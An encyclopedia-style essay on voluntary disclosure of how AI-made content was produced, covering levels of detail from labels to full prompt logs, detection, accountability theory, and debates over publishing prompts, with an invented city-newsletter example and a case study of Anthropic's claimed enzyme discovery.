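# Voluntary disclosure of how AI-made content was produced

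## What disclosing the generation process means

Process disclosure means publishing how people used artificial intelligence to make a piece of content, including which tools they used, the prompts they wrote, the source material they supplied and what they changed by hand afterwards. The content can be a news story, a research paper, an image or a council newsletter. The practice spread after ChatGPT and similar chatbots reached the public in 2022 and 2023, and it has no settled form. Disclosure may range from one line at the foot of a journalist's article to an appendix containing a researcher's every exchange with the chatbot.

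Some researchers use "disclosure" more narrowly. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) treat it as a yes-or-no matter of whether the writer reveals that AI contributed. A short notice that AI contributed is an AI label. An account of the process also explains how AI contributed, in anything from one sentence to a hundred pages.

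The usual argument for disclosure is accountability, meaning that somebody should have to answer for an article that turns out to be wrong. People who share that goal disagree about how to achieve it. Some want writers to publish their process. Others think a named person who takes responsibility is worth more than any amount of documentation. Still others trust records that software signs automatically, as under the C2PA technical standard, or compulsory labels, as in the EU's AI Act.

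### Five levels of detail

*Labeling AI-Generated News Content* (Zier and Diakopoulos, 2024) separates labels about the process from warnings that content may mislead. It leaves open how much detail a process label should give, such as whether it should cover the exact role of the tool or the checks an editor made. Disclosure can range over five levels: nothing; an AI label; a statement of tool and task; prompts and settings; and a full record, with sources, rejected outputs and human edits.

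An invented case shows the difference. A city's water department publishes its annual water-quality report as a 38-page PDF. Joan Petrie, who edits the city newsletter, uploads the PDF to a chatbot and asks for an article for residents. The draft is fluent but contains one error, a claim that nitrate has fallen since last year. A table in the report shows that it rose from 4 to 6 milligrams per liter, still under the legal limit of 10. Petrie corrects the error, rewrites the opening, cuts a paragraph and publishes the article.

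At level one the newsletter prints nothing about any of this, so the article looks like every other article. Real cities do the same. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) obtained thousands of pages of chat logs from city governments through public-records requests. The mayor of Everett had sent a member of Congress a letter written entirely by ChatGPT from a three-sentence prompt. None of the records Sanford reviewed carried a disclosure, although Everett's IT department had told staff in July 2024 to label AI material released for public policy decisions.

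Level two is an AI label, such as "We made this article with the help of AI." A resident who reads it knows that AI was involved, but not whether the chatbot wrote the whole article or only corrected the punctuation. Grading the label helps only a little. *The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (full AI), modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Petrie's article would get a 5, because that rating covers any document that someone copies whole from a language model, however much they edit it afterward. The rating shows how much AI was used, but not the tool, the PDF or what Petrie checked. Goumiri and colleagues rate their own paper at 2 and add that AI helped with brainstorming and summarizing research, but they don't name a tool.

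A statement of tool and task, level three, might read: "We drafted this article with Copilot from the city's annual water-quality report. Joan Petrie checked the figures and edited the text." The City of Cambridge (2025), in Massachusetts, requires roughly this of its staff for public-facing work. They must state that they used generative AI, give the tool's name and version, and note that city staff reviewed the result, though the city's sample credit line has a blank for the tool's name but not for the version. For newsrooms, Trusting News' *AI Resource* offers a fill-in sentence with blanks for the tool, the job it did and the checks that journalists made. Most disclosure statements in computer science are also at this level, but they give little detail. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, collected 13,867 of them from two conferences.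 Most were a sentence or two long, and the great majority mentioned polishing the prose.

At level four the city also publishes Petrie's prompt and how she had set up the software. A prompt is the text, with any attached files, that a user gives the model. Petrie's was: "Summarize this report for residents in 300 words. Keep the tone reassuring." Residents can see only at this level that the city wanted reassurance. The Washington logs contain real prompts like this. When an elderly man wrote to Bellingham that he could not afford his utilities, an official pasted his email into ChatGPT and asked for "a sympathetic response."

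Other parts of the set-up are harder to publish. Most chatbots also run on a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company behind the product that users usually cannot see. The model version is the exact release behind a product's name, and a new version can answer the same prompt differently. Answers vary even within one version because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and then picks one by weighted chance, a process called random sampling. The City of Boston therefore warns its employees that such tools, unlike a calculator, are probabilistic. A seed is the number that starts the random draws. Someone who reuses the seed with the same version, prompt and settings should get the same or similar text, but many consumer chatbots don't let users see or choose the seed.

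Level five is the full record, which includes the PDF, the whole exchange with the chatbot, the drafts Petrie threw away and a marked-up copy of her edits. This is the first level that reveals the nitrate mistake and the fact that she caught it. Researchers have begun to ask each other for this kind of record. *GUEST* (2026), a set of guidelines for scholars who use generative AI in systematic literature reviews, requires them to publish all their prompts and recommends publishing full logs of prompts and responses wherever privacy permits. If privacy prevents this, they should give anonymized examples and acknowledge that the record is incomplete.

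Hashes and digital signatures can tie such a record to particular files. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing one digit in the PDF changes the hash. If Petrie prints the hash of the water report, anyone can check whether the copy on the water department's website is the file she listed. A digital signature is made with a secret key that only the signer holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the keyholder signed that exact file. Neither shows that the report is accurate or that Petrie gave that PDF to the chatbot.

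The closest published scale to these five levels is the "traceability" scale in Xexéo's *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026). It runs from no record (T0) through informal notes (T1), prompts or excerpts (T2), and full logs with model versions and drafts (T3) to provenance that outsiders can verify independently (T4). Only T4 requires proof, so a level-five account may still fall short of it. Petrie, for example, could write a complete record from her own files and falsify half of it. Xexéo also warns that a traceable process can produce poor text.

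A more detailed disclosure is not always more informative. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), a panel of journal editors, Hswen wanted authors to disclose the tool, version, prompts and dates so that others could evaluate and reproduce the work. Glickman pointed out that after many rounds with a chatbot, even an honest author may be unable to separate their own reasoning from the machine's. The panel's comments suggest keeping specific records where feasible, but accepting that an honest summary can tell readers more than an incomplete set of prompts. Glickman also gave a good reason to keep rejected outputs, because a researcher who tries several models and reports only the most attractive result has made a selection that affects how much readers should trust the statistics.

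### Declared, recorded or detected

Everything Petrie prints about her own work is a self-declaration, so it rests on her word. It could be wrong because she lied or because she made an honest mistake. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who had written with a chatbot tried a week later to recall which ideas and sentences were their own. They made substantial errors, most often where they had mixed their work with the chatbot's. Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a form that asks academics about their AI use. In a trial with 31 authors, it produced longer and more complete statements, but the answers still depend on what the author remembers. Some people also use AI without realizing it. Partnership on AI's *10 Things You Should Know About Disclosing AI Content* (2024) relayed a report from one social media platform that many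 of its users had done so, editing their posts heavily enough to earn a label.

Software can instead record the process as it happens, so the record doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Chat services keep logs, word processors keep version histories, and some image generators attach signed metadata to the file. These records can still have gaps. Bellingham's mayor told Sanford that she had used ChatGPT for city work without logging in, so the service had saved no chats for the city to hand over.

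Detection needs no cooperation from the author. For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through Pangram, a commercial detector whose makers are among the paper's authors. Pangram classed 9.1% of the articles as wholly or partly AI-generated. An outside test cited in the paper put the detector's false-positive rate at 0.08%, so false alarms are unlikely to account for much of that figure. But for an article of mixed authorship, the result does not show what the AI did. A detector run on Petrie's article might return "mixed" but nothing about the PDF, the nitrate figure or the request for a reassuring tone. Social media platforms often rely on signals that toolmakers' software embeds in files, according to Partnership on AI.

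### Voluntary and required disclosure

The same one-sentence note from Petrie could mean different things in different cities. In Cambridge she would be following a rule, as she would in San Francisco, where the city tells staff always to disclose AI use when it contributes to public-facing content (City of San Francisco, 2025). In a city with no such rule, her disclosure would be voluntary, and readers could conclude nothing from the absence of a note on the next article.

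Disclosing the process is often voluntary even where an AI label is required. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 35 of 65 leading computer science conferences have AI disclosure policies, most of them borrowed from four professional societies. None of the four societies specifies which details a statement must contain. Authors at conferences that use these policies must disclose something, but anything beyond the minimum is their choice.

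Prompts and outputs at public bodies may also count as public records. Cambridge warns its staff of this and instructs them to save both, and the City of San José (2025) notes that records requests may reach them. Petrie's city might therefore print a level-three note while holding most of a level-five record in its files, which residents could obtain if they knew to ask.

### What accountability requires

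In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which is about European Union institutions, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify their conduct. The forum, which may be a superior, a court, an auditor, a parliament or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes this definition as widely used in research on accountability for algorithms.

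The definition is narrower than everyday usage, and several details bear on Petrie's newsletter. The explanation has to go to a specific forum, not just to the public at large. Bovens concludes that transparency alone falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by anyone in particular. Consequences only have to be possible, and they can be as informal as bad publicity. The forum doesn't have to impose them itself. Sanford had no power over Bellingham, but a follow-up story about an employee who had allegedly used ChatGPT to favor one vendor for a city contract led to an investigation there, as Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* later recounted.

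Voluntary disclosure does not fit easily with the idea of an obligation. Bovens excludes from accountability an actor who is free to give any account at all, but he allows obligations to be informal or even self-imposed, and gives voluntary audits as an example. A newsletter that promises to publish its prompts with every AI-drafted article, and to answer letters about them, has taken on a weak obligation, while one that publishes its prompts only when it chooses has taken on none.

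A chatbot is not a suitable actor to hold accountable because, as Kun (2025) points out in *Can AI be Accountable?*, people too often cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. Boston's policy leaves employees accountable for whatever they produce with the tools. When several people are involved, Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. Here, the water department wrote the report, Petrie edited the article and a supervisor may have approved it. Had the nitrate mistake reached print, a full record would have shown that the chatbot introduced it and that Petrie let it through. Such a record would be useful to a forum, but it would also give Petrie a reason to prefer a shorter note.

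Bovens's definition raises three questions about any published account of AI use. The first is whether outsiders can check it. A forum that has only Petrie's word cannot question her very far. Residents can compare the article with the PDF, but they have no easy way to confirm that the printed prompt is the one she typed. The second is whether people give an account when nobody requires it. An editor whose prompt asked for reassurance has more reason to keep quiet than one whose prompt asked for accuracy. The third is whether anyone uses the account. Some resident has to open the record, notice the word "reassuring" and take it to a council member or a reporter who can press the city for an answer.

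## The case for publishing prompts, tools and steps

People who want writers to publish their process argue that a finished text leaves out facts that would help readers decide how far to trust it. A resident who reads Joan Petrie's water-quality article cannot tell that she asked the chatbot for a reassuring tone, that she gave it a single PDF, or that its draft got the nitrate trend backwards. Supporters add that publishing the process lets other people find mistakes and repeat the work, and that it commits the author to a statement that someone may later prove false.

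### What a prompt reveals

A prompt contains the request and often the source material. It also shows roughly how much the user left to the model. Petrie's two-sentence prompt set only the audience, length and tone, so the chatbot decided everything else, including which of the report's 38 pages mattered.

Publishing prompts is most useful when an author admits to using AI but plays it down. In Story Needle's *Show me the work*, an essay about AI and authorship, Michael Andrews discusses an editorial that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller wrote for The Wall Street Journal. Readers thought it sounded like a chatbot. Druckenmiller admitted to getting AI help but insisted that the piece sounded like him, since he had been saying the same things for 15 years. Andrews points out that Druckenmiller could still have asked a chatbot to write something new from his old arguments. The prompt would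 show whether he did. "Fix the grammar in this draft" and "Write an editorial based on my speeches" imply very different amounts of work by Druckenmiller, but the same AI label would fit both.

In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published this kind of detail in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*. Claude had designed small proteins meant to latch onto 15 target proteins, and two outside companies made and tested the designs and found ones that worked against 14 of the targets. Anthropic called the human involvement minimal beyond the initial prompt, and reported that staff approved Claude's requests for network access and permission to run code, fixed infrastructure problems and ordered the finished designs for testing. It also published the prompt, which runs to roughly 30,000 tokens, or perhaps 20,000 words. For a chemistry test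 in the same article, Claude worked from a two-sentence prompt. Both runs needed little human help once they had started, but readers can see from the prompts that people put far more into the protein run beforehand.

### Finding errors and repeating the work

The most demanding proposal is from Lloyd (2025), a philosopher at Trinity College in Connecticut. In *Epistemic Responsibility*, an opinion article in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence, Lloyd sets out four standards for publications that contain AI-generated material. One is that authors should state the "operative prompts" in full, which presumably means the prompts that produced the published material. Lloyd reasons that researchers' prompts shape a model's behavior, so readers need the wording to understand a result and its limits. Ideally, authors would also document how the wording evolved and put the earlier versions in a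 supplement.

Lloyd considers the prompt essential for others to replicate the work. Suppose a resident has Petrie's prompt, the PDF and the model version, and runs the request 20 times. If eight of the drafts claim that nitrate fell, the model probably misreads that kind of table, and other cities that summarize similar reports should check theirs. If none do, the resident learns much less, because the original error may have been a rare result of random sampling, or the company may have changed the model since. Repeating a prompt can show how often a model makes a mistake, but it usually won't reproduce the original draft.

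Replication is easier when the AI has written a computer program. *How to Craft the Right Language AI Policy For Your Research Group* (Ntampaka, Burke-Spolaor and colleagues, 2026) advises astronomers that reproducibility may require them to archive or publish AI-generated code. A published program usually gives the same answer every time, whatever prompt led to it, so the code is more useful than the prompt for checking a data analysis.

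Ntampaka and colleagues also propose asking how AI contributed to a paper rather than whether it did. They suggest that a useful statement might name the tool and its version, what it was used for, which outputs the authors accepted or rejected, what they changed and how they checked the result. Their own statement names ChatGPT and Claude, lists tasks such as refining prose and suggesting titles, and says that the authors often rejected or substantially rewrote the output, but it doesn't include versions or prompts.

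Andrews would publish the editing history. Teachers who suspect that a student used a chatbot can already check the version history in Google Docs, which shows the stages of a document. If an essay appears all at once, the student probably pasted it in. Andrews thinks online readers deserve a similar view, and wants to keep the history on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties hold copies of, so that nobody can quietly rewrite an old entry. The ledger would record who changed the text at each stage and with which tools, so publishers could trace errors. In Petrie's case, it would show that the nitrate sentence came from the chatbot's draft and that she removed it. It would not show the word "reassuring" unless she also published her prompt, because she typed the word there before there was a draft to edit. A blockchain would also preserve any false entries.

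Publishing all this takes authors more work than adding a one-line label, but software can do much of the record-keeping. A user named Lecoq told The Scientist about writing literature reviews with Claude Science, Anthropic's version of Claude for researchers. The tool records how it derived each fact and which prompts led to the review. It still makes occasional mistakes, so the researchers have to check the reviews carefully, but the record gives them a place to start.

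### How much to doubt

The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its writers often say how long they spent on a piece of research and how deeply they looked into it. This is part of a norm called reasoning transparency, which is meant to let readers judge how much to trust a conclusion.

Fairless (2026), in *Reasoning transparency demands AI-use disclosure*, argues on the forum that the same norm should cover AI. Language models constantly make mistakes and are very good at making weak work look sound, so readers can't take polish as a sign of care. If writers say prominently how much AI contributed, readers can decide how skeptical to be. In technical work, the notice might also prompt them to read the details closely or try to repeat the results. Fairless also gives a reason that would apply even if the AI made no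 mistakes: people owe it to each other to make clear when they are speaking in their own voice.

Fairless does not ask for prompts. The post's own notice says the author drafted and edited the post and used Claude and Grammarly for a light copyedit. This is a level-three statement of tool and task.

A commenter called River, who mostly uses AI to edit and to talk through ideas, disagreed. River compared the demand for disclosure to making writers reveal whether they used Microsoft Word, Google Docs or a typewriter, and argued that whatever the tool, the work still belongs to the author, who is responsible for its accuracy. Fairless agreed that expecting people to disclose the use of a dictionary would be ridiculous, and was happy to leave the matter to social norms. But Fairless asked River to imagine going through 80 pages of calculations by someone whose calculator routinely makes random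 errors. In theory the author has checked them all, but Fairless worries that many authors don't, and would rather know that they used such a calculator.

River and Fairless agree about who is responsible but disagree about whether readers can assume that a responsible author has done the checking. River is more convincing when the AI only edited the text, or when readers can check the result themselves in a minute. Fairless is more convincing about the 80 pages, because checking them may take nearly as long as writing them, and an author in a hurry will be tempted to skip it. Readers would learn more from "I redid every tenth page by hand and found two errors" than from the name of the tool.

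### A statement that someone can disprove

An author who publishes specific details about the process can be proved wrong, while one who publishes nothing runs no such risk and one who gives a vague notice runs little. If Petrie's newsletter says only that the city made the article with the help of AI, later evidence is unlikely to contradict it. Suppose it instead prints her prompt, names the PDF and says that she checked every figure. A public-records request for the chat log could then show that she typed something else, and a reader with the PDF could find a wrong figure that she had vouched for. Petrie would know this before she published, which gives her a reason to check the figures. How often outsiders could expose a false prompt is a separate problem.

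Lloyd's standards include a commitment of this kind. Because language models invent references, somebody has to confirm that every reference the AI supplied is correct, that the sources support the claims, and that the text doesn't copy or closely paraphrase other work. The paper must identify this person at the top and give contact details. A reader who finds an invented reference then knows who made the false statement and how to reach them.

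Lloyd also wants authors who used no AI to say so. When a paper has no notice, readers can't tell whether its author used no AI or used it without saying so. If every paper carried a statement, an author who wanted to hide AI use would have to lie.

The least practical standard requires authors to set AI-generated text apart with block quotations or a different font. That would suit a paper that reproduces a few paragraphs from a chatbot, but it would work poorly for Petrie's article because she rewrote some of the chatbot's sentences and kept others. Anyone who had a long exchange with a chatbot would also face the difficulty Glickman described.

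### Where the disclosure would go

Lloyd wants the AI notice placed in a paper's header, on a separate line from the authors' names, and mentioned in the abstract. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, rejects AI as a co-author and asks authors to describe their AI use in the methods section, where Lloyd thinks it is too easy to miss. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors also rejects AI co-authors, and Lloyd thinks its advice leaves authors too much room to be ambiguous. Lloyd doesn't think professional bodies need to ratify the four standards, and hopes they will spread until the whole community expects them.

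A custom like that depends on each author's goodwill, which bothered some people who replied to Fairless. Clara Torres Latorre liked the notice at the top of the post but wanted the forum to build one in, for example as a menu where writers choose their level of AI involvement. Nick Laing suggested a checkbox.

Web developers are discussing a similar idea for all web pages. Weekly (2026), in *Element-level AI content disclosure in HTML*, proposed it to a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Weekly's draft marks how much AI contributed to one part of a page with `ai-disclosure`, an attribute in the page's HTML code that software can read but visitors don't normally see. According to W3C's *AI Content Disclosure Community Group* page, the scale would run from entirely human writing, through AI-assisted text and AI-written text that a human reviewed,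 to text that no human oversaw. The blog shkspr.mobi reproduces an example from the draft in which a section about a six-month investigation carries the value "none".

Another attribute, `ai-prompt-url`, holds the web address of the prompt and is the part of the draft closest to what Lloyd wants. Petrie's city could mark her article as AI-written and human-reviewed, link to her prompt, and mark the mayor's column beside it as human-written. A browser could then show readers a button that opens the prompt, and researchers could collect thousands of prompts automatically. But the city would choose what to put on the linked page and could edit or delete it later.

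The draft is a proposal, not part of the HTML standard. In February 2026, Weekly proposed a community group to work on it, and four other people supported its creation. W3C lets outsiders run such groups and says hosting one does not imply endorsement. The group scheduled its first public meeting for May 11 and another for June 8, with the choice of technical mechanism still on the agenda. There had been little public movement, according to shkspr.mobi.

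Doğu Abaris, one of the group's supporters, has drafted a simpler signal. *AI-Disclosure Header* (Abaris, 2026) would put the notice in the information that a web server sends along with a page, mainly for crawlers and archiving tools. The notice would cover everything the server sends at once, so it could not separate Petrie's article from the mayor's column. The draft was set to expire on August 3, 2026.

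These mechanisms give publishers little reason to use them. Fabien Gandon, a researcher at the French institute Inria, asked Weekly whether anyone had discussed incentives for publishers beyond EU rules.

### A test case: Claude and the CRISPR-like system

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists." The system combines a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, with a series of DNA repeats. The comparison to CRISPR attracted a lot of attention because biologists first noticed CRISPR, the basis of modern gene editing, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA.

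About 950 Claude agents, copies of the model that carry out long tasks on their own, spent 21 hours on the search. They identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026). Constantin reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) that one agent had spotted the repeats by eye. Press coverage emphasized the lack of human help. In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (2026), Bassi called the work a major advancement because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own.

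Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already been studying the same enzymes for four years but had not published its findings. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times, reported that the team had also been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them.

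How far people guided the search is also unclear. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) compares several descriptions Anthropic has given of their role. The announcement limits the scientists' involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work." Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely." Anthropic's technical report describes two phases. In the first, the search ran "without human intervention" and ended with written reports for human reviewers. In the second, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." These accounts may be compatible, since the announcement may have meant only the search. But the blogger could raise the question only because Anthropic had published a detailed account alongside the simple one. This is what supporters of disclosure mean when they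 say that a published account commits its author.

A complete log of the work would settle some of the argument. It would begin with the initial prompt. The August protein prompt was 30,000 tokens long, so the claim that people contributed only a prompt means little until others can read it. If the September prompt told the agents to look for repeats next to reverse transcriptases, people steered the search closely, and "high-level direction" understates their part. If it only asked for unusual enzymes, Anthropic's description is accurate. The agents' sessions would show how 3,500 candidates were narrowed to 20, whether a person set the criteria, and whether any agent opened a document from Copenhagen. The second phase of the log would contain the authors' instructions in order.

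Few people could read the whole record. The technical report gives a total of 215.6 million tokens, which would take more than five years of full-time work to read at an ordinary speed, although the agents may have processed much of the same text repeatedly. Critics would have to search the record for particular words or have another model do so.

Even a complete log of that run would omit some human guidance. Anthropic's scientists may have tried other searches first and learned from them what to ask for. They may also have discussed the agents' reports among themselves before deciding what to pursue. Anthropic says that in its lab's approach, agents "collaborate with humans in every step of the process," and much of that collaboration could happen in conversations that no software records.

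The log also couldn't resolve Mestre's worry about training, because training ends before the run begins. A model that had learned the Copenhagen findings in training might appear to notice the repeats itself. Outsiders would need to see Claude's training data to test Anthropic's denial. Mestre has stopped using Claude despite the denial, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Who was first also depends on other evidence, above all the Copenhagen team's own notes. Mestre says the team first came across the enzymes in 2022 and had known about the repeats for more than a year.

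Some biologists object to the word "discovery." The agents found a pattern around a known enzyme. In a viral post later endorsed by Eli Lilly's chief executive, one biologist argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Anthropic doesn't yet know what this one does. Its technical report says the researchers "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active." Finding out will take more laboratory experiments, and publishing every prompt would not change that.

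## The case that process disclosure is only symbolic

Skeptics of process disclosure doubt that asking authors to report their process makes anyone answer for the result, though they accept that a prompt can be revealing. An article in Times Higher Education gives the example of a student who must acknowledge AI help and can meet the requirement by writing "I did not use AI", whether or not that is true. Lloyd's hope that every paper will carry a statement about AI has the same problem, because a one-line lie has no consequences for the author until someone discovers it.

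Beyond that shared doubt, the critics disagree. Avi Staiman, whose company helps researchers who write in English as an additional language, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Back to Basics* (February 2026) that authors are responsible for their work whatever tools they use, so journals gain little from detailed reports. Andrea Reyes Elizondo and Peter Tarras had nearly the opposite worry. In Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* (October 2025), they argued that tidy disclosure forms make AI use look acceptable before anyone has settled whether it is. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (2025), Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues withdrew their earlier support for a disclosure rule, mostly for practical reasons.

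### Responsible whatever the tool

Staiman thinks publishers ask authors the wrong question. Asking "How did you use AI?" treats AI use as a separate event, when AI now comes with ordinary software, and treats polishing a sentence the same as running a statistical analysis. Authors respond with prompt logs, screenshots and appendices, which editors have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate. Staiman would rather publishers asked whether the data are reliable, whether others can reproduce the results and who is responsible for them.

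Under this scheme, authors would tick the kinds of work they used AI for, without describing their workflow or sharing prompts. They would declare nothing about brainstorming, drafting, editing or translation. They would have to declare AI use in cleaning data, running statistics or writing code, and editors would examine those uses closely. Authors would also confirm that they take full responsibility for the data, analyses and interpretations "regardless of the tools used," and that AI did not replace their judgment in analytical decisions.

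Staiman answers the objection that such a promise carries no real penalty by proposing that penalties depend on the damage. A journal would ignore undisclosed help with prose unless it found misconduct or deception. It would publish a correction for a minor error and retract a paper that contained invented data or an analysis nobody could reproduce.

Staiman is right about the editors, since no journal will read a log as long as the one behind Claude's enzyme search, and a small journal may have nobody qualified to judge even a short one. The scheme also keeps a good deal of process disclosure, because authors who used AI for their methods or analysis would have to give more detail.

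The exemption for writing is harder to defend. Staiman reasons that help with drafting does not affect data or methods. But Petrie's chatbot only drafted text, and it wrote that nitrate levels had fallen when they had risen. Staiman also recalled, in reply to a reader's comment, asking an AI tool to help format an article and finding that it had added an invented reference.

Penalties for bad outcomes would cover a wrong nitrate figure, which a reader can check against the PDF, but not emphasis. An article could leave out the rise in nitrate and still contain no false sentence. If the newsletter prints only "Joan Petrie is responsible for this article," a resident can ask her whether it is accurate, and she can truthfully say yes. A better question is why the city wanted a reassuring tone, but a resident is unlikely to think of it without seeing the prompt. Naming Petrie gives Bovens's forum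 an actor, but the forum still needs to know what to ask her. With the CRISPR-like system, too, everyone already knew which company was responsible, and the useful questions came from Anthropic's technical report.

A promise of responsibility is also easy to copy. Mohapatra and Pruthi found one three-paragraph disclosure, word for word, in 95 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Overlap in authorship did not explain the repetition. In the disclosure, authors declare that AI had no part in the research ideas and that they take full responsibility for the text. Pangram classed the disclosure as AI-generated. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that such disclosures are performative, written to comply with a policy and not to inform anyone. Although 71% of the 109 computer scientists they surveyed expected a disclosure to include a statement of responsibility, only 23% of the disclosures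 at ICLR and 2% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, had one.

### Reporting a use does not justify it

Reyes Elizondo and Tarras were responding to GAIDeT, the Generative AI Delegation Taxonomy, a standard list of research tasks that people hand over to AI. Its creators introduced it on the same blog, in Leiden Madtrics' *GAIDeT*, because they found many disclosures too vague or missing. A researcher ticks tasks on an online checklist, such as generating ideas, choosing methods, and analyzing data, and the software produces a standard paragraph for the paper.

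Reyes Elizondo and Tarras object that GAIDeT's creators never explain what editors and readers should do with the declaration. It is supposed to help them tell legitimate uses of AI from illegitimate ones, but researchers have not agreed which are which. The critics call the result an "as if ethics." GAIDeT's creators had compared the declaration to a statement of funding or conflicts of interest. Reyes Elizondo and Tarras answer that handing a task to AI is a decision about method, so researchers should have to defend it, including by explaining why they trust a model whose workings they cannot inspect. Their other complaints, which no list of tasks would address, concern the AI industry's use of other people's data, exploitation of workers, and consumption of water and minerals, as well as the skills researchers lose when they stop doing their own reading and writing.

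More detail would not fully answer them either. A level-five record of Petrie's work would not settle whether a city should let a chatbot choose what residents read about their water.

A comment under the essay defends GAIDeT as infrastructure, "not an ethical manifesto." The commenter argues that the list makes AI use visible and that the ethical debate may stay theoretical without such records. The Washington chat logs support this. People can reasonably disagree about whether an official should ask ChatGPT for sympathy on behalf of a man who can't afford his utilities, but the public could not discuss the case until Sanford obtained the prompt. An entry such as "drafting correspondence" would have hidden the issue. The criticism therefore applies more to checklists than to published prompts.

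Reyes Elizondo and Tarras also fear that reporting will replace judgment, and a recent change at FAccT, a computer science conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, gives them some support. For its 2026 meeting, FAccT banned text generated by language models and allowed only disclosed help with grammar, formatting and fluency. *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) now allows authors to use AI to create content if they disclose it appropriately and remain fully responsible for the work. The conference thus asks authors to report a use it previously banned, although the organizers did decide what is acceptable and announced it openly.

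The Leiden Madtrics essay ends with its own disclosure that Reyes Elizondo and Tarras wrote it without generative AI, a claim readers must take on trust.

### Why Hosseini and colleagues changed their minds

In 2023, Mohammad Hosseini and Kristi Holmes, both now at Northwestern University, wanted much of what Lloyd wants. In *Transparent disclosure of artificial intelligence tools in writing scholarly manuscripts*, they told researchers to record their prompts and the dates of their queries, publish these records as supplementary material "to enable verification," and identify the sections of text that AI had affected.

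Two years later, Hosseini and colleagues made an exception for AI that only improves the grammar, style and readability of existing text, and they now think disclosure should be voluntary in that case. They treat text that AI writes from scratch differently, because it draws on earlier publications and obscures where the ideas came from.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that authors should not take credit for a machine's work, but they think that as AI becomes a standard part of word processors, its help with sentences will deserve no more acknowledgment than the word processor itself. Researchers who collect samples by mail don't thank the post office. This resembles River's typewriter argument on the EA Forum and has the same limit, because readers may want to know about AI for reasons other than credit. The paper includes an example from an anonymous reviewer. An author asks AI to shorten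 a sentence that reports no difference between male and female participants, and the new version reports no difference "across genders," replacing sex with gender, which the author may not have intended. Hosseini and colleagues reply that authors must check the revised text.

Critics also consider accurate disclosure impractical. To help readers judge particular claims, an author would have to identify the tool, the prompt and the affected sentence every time. Few would do it, so most would write one blanket line that helps nobody. Journals could not enforce the rule because they can't always detect AI text.

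But the exemption depends on the difference between revising text and writing it. Hosseini and colleagues say this difference holds because AI delivers what users request, so someone who asks for better grammar will get better grammar. If so, the prompt is the best evidence of which kind of help an author received, as with Druckenmiller's editorial, and a voluntary rule lets the author keep it private. Detection may be less of an obstacle than they assumed, given the low false-positive rate that Russell and colleagues cite for Pangram, but a detector's result does not show whether the author asked for corrections or new paragraphs.

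Their remaining reason is bias, since reviewers who learn that an author had help with English may guess that the author is not a native speaker and judge the paper more harshly. An opinion piece from the Oxford e-Research Centre (2025) makes a similar complaint, though it accepts that openness about process is useful in research methods. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, a 2026 preprint, adds that reviewers have settled ways of reading a statement of competing interests but none for a statement about AI, and warns that some will therefore take the AI statement as a sign of less effort or less original work.

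To prevent this, Hosseini and colleagues suggest checkboxes, with labels such as "Grammar Check," that authors can choose to tick at submission and that become visible only after publication. The boxes would protect authors just as well if the journal made them compulsory. Mohapatra and Pruthi similarly propose hiding disclosures of language help during review. The risk of bias is therefore a good reason to delay disclosure but a weaker reason to make it optional.

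### Seeing a system and governing it

These doubts belong to an older argument about transparency. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limitations of the belief that people who can see inside a system will understand it and then be able to govern it. The paper is mainly about the algorithms that companies and governments use.

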